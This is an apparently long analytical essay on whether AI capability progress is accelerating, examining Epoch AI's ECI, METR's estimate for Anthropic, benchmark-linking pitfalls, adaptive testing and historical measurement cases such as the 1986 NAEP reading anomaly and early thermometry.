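On the ECI, conventional models improve by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. The slope for conventional models depends heavily on GPT-4, the earliest of the ten models on Epoch AI's conventional line. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model on the line, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Without GPT-4, the slope is nearly 11 points a year. Reasoning models would still start about 5 points higher, but they would improve 1.3 times as fast as conventional ones instead of 2.2 times.

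The start date can even reverse the verdict, as the scores of the leading models show.

| Period | Gain in ECI points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 16.5 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to o1 | 16.2 | 20 |
| o1 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 19.8 | 13 |

Progress appears to have sped up after o1 if the trend starts at GPT-4, but to have slowed down if it starts at Claude 3 Opus. Neither starting point is clearly wrong. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out, so a trend that starts there begins at an unusually high point. But leaving GPT-4 out discards a year in which the record score hardly rose.

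GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If the score were at the bottom of that range and the other scores were unchanged, the conventional slope would be almost 9 points a year. Epoch AI's April study was less exposed to this problem because it extended the ECI back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and checked whether dropping any single model changed which curve did best.

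### How soon a doubling would show

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used simulated data to try to estimate how long it would take to notice if the pace of progress doubled. They simulated models whose ability rises steadily and then suddenly rises faster, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rises at a constant rate. Their software used only the resulting scores to estimate the models' abilities. It then fitted a line with one bend to the abilities of the leading models over time, and reported an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor.

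With moderate noise and every model speeding up at once, the software detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

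The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If progress sped up in one period out of ten and the method caught every case, then over 100 periods it would detect 10 real accelerations and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of its detections would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

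On real scores, the method found a bend in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the preset threshold of two. The first reasoning model came out five months after the bend, which makes it harder to attribute the change to reasoning models. But the flat year after GPT-4 may have made the estimated date too early.

The simulations also assume that the difficulty of new benchmarks rises at a constant rate, regardless of how capable models become. In practice, designers look for tasks that current models fail. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how reliable the method is when models and benchmarks change together, as they did in 2024.

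### Benchmarks that changed along with the models

Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as benchmark designers were moving from exam questions and reading tests to competition mathematics, programming and long tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning works best on these kinds of tasks, so part of the measured acceleration may come from the change of tests.

Suppose that models' knowledge grows by half a unit a year and their reasoning by two units, both at a constant rate. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight rises by 0.8 units a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, the index rises by 1.7 units a year, more than twice as fast, although neither ability is growing faster than before. This can happen to the ECI without anyone reweighting it, because once the leading models have nearly mastered the older tests, the newer ones largely determine those models'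 scores.

Newer benchmarks may also separate reasoning models more sharply. The ECI estimates each benchmark's discrimination to allow for this, but the estimate depends on the models that link new tests to old ones. Suppose a benchmark's true discrimination is 0.20, but a weak link between the new and old tests produces an estimate of 0.12. A rise in score from 27% to 73% then counts as 17 ECI points instead of 10.

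The time horizon could be distorted in the same way, because METR's suite also consists mostly of technical tasks that a program can score, and METR added longer tasks as models improved. Enlarging the suite made METR's recent trend steeper. If both measures rely mostly on the same kinds of task, their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it appears.

Epoch AI gives this explanation some support. It notes that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The straight-line trend on WeirdML is also weak evidence for this explanation.

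Changes in benchmarks over time cannot fully explain the apparent speed-up. In December 2024, the reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, 7.5 points more than Google's conventional Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two models came out within a week of each other, so the gap cannot come from a change of benchmarks over time, although it could come from benchmarks that favour reasoning models. That explanation is less plausible for ARC-AGI-1, because its puzzles date from 2019, too early to have been chosen to suit such models. The o3 preview beat the best contest entry on that test by about 20 points. But contest entries had already improved a lot during 2024 without o3, so reasoning models account for only part of that year's rise.

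The jump in scores when reasoning models arrived therefore looks well supported, but the steeper slope afterwards is less certain. An index restricted to benchmarks from before 2024 could test whether newer benchmarks caused the steeper slope, provided the older ones still separated the leading models. If the index showed the same change of slope, newer benchmarks could not be the cause. A similar change on tasks that need human judges would be even stronger evidence, because it would show that the acceleration extends beyond tasks that programs can check.

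The bias could also run the other way and partly hide a real acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a collection of posts on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) raises the possibility that capability indexes tend to form straight lines because benchmark designers react to new models, or developers to new benchmarks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

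| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figure for all developers is lower, which METR says could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also acknowledges that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

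The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens without this qualification, stating more broadly that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because the redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

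Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. The public estimate cannot establish this, because its interval runs from well below a factor of two to above it.

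In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist writes that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed no comparable change until late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, by a factor of about two, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. That would explain Anthropic's acceleration without AI speeding up research.

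Epoch AI's public scores partly support this account. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. But the first period includes a 7.5-point gain in four months, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model. Some of the benefit of reasoning therefore came well before the supposed break.

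An industry-wide trend can also speed up even if no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over the period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. Total revenue grew faster because Anthropic's share increased. Progress at the capability frontier can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead from a slower one.

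### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

In April 2026 Anthropic announced two models nine days apart that seemed to show different trends. The company had fitted a line with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend, while Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, less than a month ahead.

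The estimated acceleration depended on which model marked the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The higher figure comes from a very short period that ends with an exceptionally strong model.

Opus 4.7 is not proof that the pace was unchanged, because it was not Anthropic's most capable model. Mythos Preview belonged to a larger class of models, so its gain may have come from a one-time increase in size. A one-time gain of 5.8 points would leave Anthropic permanently about five months ahead of its old schedule, whereas a doubled pace would put it another year ahead each year. Telling the two apart requires results from several later models.

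Those models now exist, and their results support a faster pace, though not necessarily a doubling. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with no other change. With the internal models that METR included, Mowshowitz considers that explanation untenable, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

The results from the internal models are also consistent with a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the points quite well. When the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, it was 1.69 times the old one. A line through the Opus models alone rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos class. The two slopes cannot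 both last for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that Opus was catching up by learning from Mythos.

### Release dates and unreleased models

Trend lines usually plot models by release date, which may be weeks or months after the company first had the model. A constant delay moves the whole line to the right without changing its slope, but if the delay shrinks or grows over time, progress can appear to speed up or slow down.

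Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, each 7 points better than the last, so it improves by 14 points a year. It releases the first two models three months after finishing them and the third immediately. The second and third releases are three months apart, so the company seems to have doubled its pace to 28 points a year. A chart that dates older models by release and unreleased ones by completion would have the same error. A backlog of research can also make steady work look like a sudden acceleration, as gw argues happened with OpenAI's loss.

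Anthropic's delay in releasing models is long enough to affect the measured trend. The charts that Kaplan published in December include three unreleased models, which 凤凰网 dates to August, September and November 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that one internal model scores 186.3 on the AECI, while the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. At 29 points a year, that gap equals nearly three months of progress. If a company shortened such a delay over a year, its public releases would show up to three extra months of progress, which could make a steady pace look up to 25% faster.

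### The record of forecasts

Models released after a trend line is drawn test it best, because the line could not have been fitted to them. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, drawn from data of 1 September 2026, reached about 168 in the second week of November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that week and scored 174, at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the line. GPT-6 Astra had also scored above the line in September. Epoch AI changed its method in between, but this moved strong models' scores by only about a point on average, so it explains little of Fable 5.2's lead. Two models above the line suggest that progress may have sped up, but Mythos Preview was also well above its trend, and Opus 4.7 then scored close to it.

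Some people who follow AI professionally have also expected too little acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted that progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

Forecasts can turn out too low even when progress has not sped up. Someone who expects a steady trend to fade will forecast too low if it merely continues. But a straight-line extrapolation that Ho and colleagues made as if in September 2024 also came out slightly low. These few cases give little reason to assume that a trend is about to slow, though we can't tell from them whether the next few years will follow a straight line or a steeper curve.

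## What a better measurement would require

The faults of current measures suggest what a better one would need. Each requirement in the table would prevent a specific failure.

| Requirement | Failure it would prevent |
|---|---|
| A stated population of tasks, sampled by a published rule | An index that drifts towards whichever kinds of test are in fashion |
| Questions well above the frontier | Saturation |
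| Hidden anchor items that return in each edition | A new series of scores with every new version |
| Fixed software, attempts and budget, with the cost reported | Higher spending or better tools that look like better models |
| Invariance checks on every question | Leaks and practice that raise scores more than ability |
| A separate score for each ability | An average that hides a weakness |
| Anchors outside the test, such as human groups or results at work | Steps whose size depends only on an assumed curve |
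| An analysis plan set in advance | An acceleration that appears only with a certain start date |

The ECI, METR's time horizon and pretraining loss each meet some but not all of these requirements. An analysis plan is the easiest to add. Before new results arrive, analysts would publish the start date, the rule for which models count, the trend shapes they will compare and the size of change that would count as an acceleration. They should also publish their method's false-alarm rate, which averaged 38% for the method Ho and colleagues simulated.

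Designers of a better test would need to state the population of tasks that its questions are drawn from. That population might be problems in ten named fields that take a skilled person between an hour and a month, with a tenth of the questions from each field. Designers would then draw questions at random instead of keeping the ones that current models fail.

Hard questions are the most expensive requirement, because someone has to pay for them years before they provide much information. Suppose the best model's ability rises by one unit a year on the logistic curve, and a test has to last five years. The difficulty of its hardest questions must be about five units above the ability of today's best model, which would solve fewer than 1% of them. After three years, the best model would still solve only 12%.

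### Linking two editions through shared questions

Suppose the 2026 and 2027 editions of a test share 40 anchor items. Analysts estimate model abilities and item difficulties separately for each edition, setting the average model's ability to 0 each time. The anchors have an average difficulty of 0.4 on the 2026 scale and −0.9 on the 2027 scale. The average model therefore had about a 40% chance of answering a typical anchor correctly in 2026 and a 71% chance in 2027.

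The questions are the same, so the difference of 1.3 must come from the zero point, which moved up as the models improved. Adding 1.3 to each 2027 ability converts it to the 2026 scale, so a 2027 model at 0.5 moves to 1.8.

Suppose ten of the 40 anchors leaked into the training data of the 2027 models, so they look two units easier. This lowers the anchors' average difficulty by 10 × 2 / 40 = 0.5, to −1.4. The analysts then add 1.8 instead of 1.3, and every 2027 model's score is 0.5 too high. If this happened at every yearly link, scores would be 2 units too high after four years.

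Checking the anchors one by one would expose this leak, because 30 of them would shift by about 1.3 and the other ten by 3.3. Analysts could then drop the ten and recalculate. But if all 40 had leaked equally, they would all shift by 3.3, and the leak would look like very fast progress. Keeping the anchors secret therefore matters even when analysts check each one.

AI researchers can also link tests from different years by running a stored 2026 model on the 2027 test. Schools can't do this because their pupils change over time. The stored model cannot have learned from a later leak, so researchers could identify questions that became easier only for newer models. Anyone can store a freely downloadable model, but researchers can test an old private model only if its developer keeps it available.

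### The 1986 reading anomaly

A case from American schools shows what can happen when a test changes in the middle of a series. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds. In 1986, reading scores fell steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds, and the 17-year-olds seemed to have lost about two years of growth since 1984. But 13-year-olds had improved slightly, according to *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988). Test publishers and state authorities told NAEP officials that they had not seen similar declines, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988).

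Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but several other things had changed at once. Messick's *The 1986 NAEP Design* (1985) lists a new definition of age eligibility and a move from three testing periods in the school year to one. Rothman's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988) reports that a government panel found pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had answered more background questions. Most of the panel blamed the test for the apparent decline, but one member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real and that a move away from phonics had contributed to it.

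The pupils and the test had changed at the same time, so the existing data could not separate their effects. In 1988 NAEP therefore ran a bridge study that gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to comparable groups of pupils. If one group scored 8 points lower, for example, the difference would have to come from the test.

The resulting report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), concluded that the decline probably arose because the 1986 test asked the 1984 questions in a different context. It estimated that reading had actually declined only slightly and had recovered by 1988. According to Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), NAEP still withheld the 1986 results because nobody fully understood them. The report by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues advised: "When measuring change, do not change the measure."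 It also recommended counting new questions towards a trend only after they have appeared in two consecutive assessments.

A change to the harness, the software around an AI model, can shift every score even if the questions stay the same. Testers who change it should therefore run a set of models with both the old and the new version.

NAEP handled a later change more safely, but this required testing extra pupils. In 2004 it tested about 28,000 pupils under its old procedures and 46,000 under its new ones, so it tested more than a third of the pupils only to protect the trend. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that the two sets of results differed by just a few points.

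If a test is kept unchanged, its content goes out of date. Haertel notes that the first mathematics objectives included slide-rule computation and the reading objectives included library card catalogues. NAEP responded by running two series, a long-term one that changes little and a main one that follows the curriculum. Their trends don't quite match where they overlap, and by 2016 NAEP had twice postponed the long-term tests, mainly for lack of money. Disagreement between tests is common enough that *Two Watches* develops a statistical model to reconcile the different trends that tests show for the same pupils.

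Two series would suit AI as well. A small hidden test could stay fixed for the trend while public benchmarks follow new abilities.

### Rating what a question demands

Most estimates of a question's difficulty depend on which models took the test. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead rate each question by what it requires. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above" and three example questions per level. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A difficult syllogism might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

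GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people. The researchers then tested 15 models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To keep other demands from interfering, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher than the one being measured.

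This measure doesn't depend on the mix of questions the way an average score does. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science, which gave it an ability of 4.3. If the researchers had added 500 copies of each level-5 question, its score would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. A model's ability also stays the same when researchers add other models to the comparison, whereas its ECI can change.

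The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark tests and how wide a range of difficulty it covers. A civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also required considerable use of most of the other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could barely detect improvement.

Zhou and colleagues say the abilities they measure lie on a ratio scale, but written rubrics cannot establish that. The scale for amount of work, for example, rises with the logarithm of human working time, so its designers decided in advance to count each doubling as an equal step. The ratings also depend on which AI model applies the rubrics. A long series would have to keep using GPT-4o as the rater or rerate the old questions whenever the rater changed.

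The question set is also too easy for today's frontier models. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, running from 5 to "10 or above", for questions that reach the top of the first set. Old ratings would stay valid, so researchers could extend the scale without starting again.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

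A test with questions at every level wastes most of them on any one model. Adaptive testing, which schools have used for decades, avoids this by choosing each question in the light of the previous answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) adapted it to AI in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. Their software then gives a new model the unused question with the most information about its ability:

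information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. When a is 1, a question provides 0.25 units of information if P is 50%, but only about 0.05 if P is 95%. A hundred questions at 50% therefore measure the model's ability about as precisely as 500 at 95%.

Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on six models at many stages of their training. They used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. With 50 questions per benchmark, the predictions were off by an average of 8.8 places, compared with 15.2 for the ordinary score on 50 random questions. With 500 questions the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so the method helps most when few questions can be used. It also avoided faulty questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. Its sets of 100 questions contained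 an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in random sets.

Adaptive testing can delay saturation but not prevent it. Late in one model's training, its ordinary score on a common-sense test had levelled off, while the adaptive estimate of its ability kept rising. But the method assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 models solved, so it cannot rank those questions. A much stronger new model would quickly reach them, and the test could no longer measure it precisely.

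Demand ratings could fill part of this gap, since they give a provisional order for questions that no model has solved. *Scales++* (2025) already uses 16 of Zhou and colleagues' scales to choose small sets of test questions. But leaks would be a greater risk than in an ordinary test, because every model starts with the same question and models of similar ability then see many of the same ones. A few leaked questions could therefore affect all the leading models.

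### People as fixed points

A group of people can anchor a scale because the group's abilities change little from year to year. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* applied this idea to the ECI, and the extension to four abilities followed in August 2026. Human groups also give the scores a meaning outside the index, such as "level with an expert in the field".

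The single-scale version from August leaves out eight benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for models, including ARC-AGI, so it makes models look better relative to people than it would with those tests included. The four-ability version keeps them and extends recent trends to estimate when the best models will overtake each group of people. On fluid intelligence, models would reach the level of experts working in their own field by spring 2027 and that of the top human performers by mid-2028. On long practical tasks, they would surpass committees of experts by mid-2027.

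Those dates could easily change, because the human levels for long practical tasks are based on only a few measurements. The four runs that disagreed with the rest placed people much lower on that scale. If those runs are right, models are about to pass every group. Some human scores are also almost uninformative. Skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below chance, so the test cannot show how far below its range they are.

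Testing groups of people is more useful for detecting that a test has changed than for correcting for the change. If comparable groups score lower on a new edition, that edition is probably harder for people. It may not be harder for models by the same amount, or at all, because people and models struggle with different things.

### Predicting performance on new tasks

The most important test of a measure of general reasoning is whether it can predict performance on tasks that were not used to build it. A measure that only summarises past benchmarks will fail this test, however well it fits them.

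Zhou and colleagues ran a version of it. For each model, they trained a program to predict from the demand ratings which questions the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two programs that used the questions' wording instead. The table shows how often each program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.50.

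| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Simple word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings did best where prediction was hardest, which is good evidence that they capture something general. But predictive accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for reasoning models. It dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of very hard questions. If they are right, the method is weakest for the kind of model that now leads the field.

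These programs learned from each model's results. Measuring a trend requires a rule that also holds for models that don't exist yet. Suppose that between 130 and 150 on some index, every 10 points halves the number of corrections a supervisor makes on a fixed type of project. Researchers could publish that rule and then check it on models between 150 and 170. If corrections kept halving every 10 points, 10 points would have the same practical meaning in both ranges. If the next 10 points cut corrections by only a tenth, either 10 points would represent a smaller improvement than before, or models would have improved more at tests than at projects.

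If the prediction succeeded, a company could use the measure to estimate how much supervision its next model is likely to need. Success would not prove that each halving is an equal gain in ability, because a renumbered scale with a matching rule would predict equally well. Researchers would also have to choose the outcome in advance, since anyone who checks twenty outcomes will probably find one that fits.

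### How thermometers got their unit

Temperature once had the same problem with units, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early instrument makers marked two fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, and divided the space between them evenly. But mercury and alcohol expand differently, so two thermometers that matched at both fixed points could disagree in between. Finding out which liquid expanded evenly seemed to require a thermometer already known to be accurate.

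Scientists got out of this circle gradually. Boiling water was an unreliable fixed point, so in 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam above it instead. Jean-André Deluc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and found that mercury thermometers came closest to the temperatures he calculated. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which is only roughly true.

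In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that didn't need this assumption. He checked only whether thermometers of the same type gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made of different glass gave readings that differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers matched closely even when they held air of different densities. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. With James Joule, he measured how far real gases departed from the theory, so that scientists could correct their thermometers.

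Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each generation used an imperfect standard to build a better one, which then exposed the old one's faults. AI researchers could try the same, and models are in some ways easier to study than people. A model can take a test a thousand times without getting tired, and its developer can retrain it without one part of the original training. Pretraining loss also follows laws that are more regular than most in psychology.

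AI measurement may still not follow the same path. Over ordinary temperatures, most thermometers differed only slightly, so scientists were correcting small distortions. Measures of AI, such as the time horizon and the ECI, differ on the basic shape of progress. Thermometry also had a fixed reference in the boiling point of water, whereas benchmark designers write harder questions when models improve.

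People could also usually agree which of two objects was hotter long before they could measure temperature, but they disagree strongly about how capable AI is. There may not be a single quantity to measure, as Michell suspected of mental abilities. Kelvin's definition of temperature came more than a century after Fahrenheit's mercury thermometer, and people who want to know the pace of AI now can't wait nearly that long.

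### Tracking specific outcomes instead

Another option is to measure particular things that people care about instead of using a general scale. Someone worried about hacking can follow security incidents, newly discovered software flaws, insurance premiums and tests of hacking skill. Someone interested in jobs can follow employment, wages and productivity. None of these is a clean measure of AI, but people can understand why a doubling of unemployment matters without a theory of intelligence.

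Money has the advantage of already having a unit. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more able the model is. Epoch AI hopes to connect the two by finding out how much revenue an extra ECI point brings. It also expects more tests in the form of repeated case studies. One existing example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs.

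The main drawback of relying on outcomes is delay. Companies need time to reorganise their work around a new model, and a serious security incident shows that models can hack only after the harm is done. Epoch AI thinks cybersecurity benchmarks had arguably provided a warning before an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outcomes also have many causes. Insurance premiums can fall because insurers compete harder, and revenue can rise because a company signs a few large contracts.

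Outcomes and test results can also change at very different rates. During 2025, METR's longest measured time horizon grew from about one hour to about five. Over roughly the same period, METR's studies of working programmers went from showing that AI slowed them down by about 20% to showing, with many caveats, a speedup of about 20%. The programmer studies are more useful to an employer, but they would have been a poor guide to how fast the models were improving.

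Separate outcomes also cannot be added up, because they have no common unit. If hacking skill doubles while the quality of legal work stays the same, we cannot tell whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. A general index can at least show that many abilities have begun to improve faster at once, which is the use Epoch AI stresses for the ECI. But it requires hidden questions and repeated testing of old models, and people may read more into a point than it can support.

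A general scale also requires much earlier decisions than tracking specific outcomes does. Records of revenue, employment and security incidents will probably still exist in 2030, so researchers can decide later which to study. But nobody will be able to test a 2026 model that its developer has deleted, or make a question secret again after it has leaked. Even people who expect specific outcomes to be more informative therefore have a reason to store today's models and set aside secret questions now.
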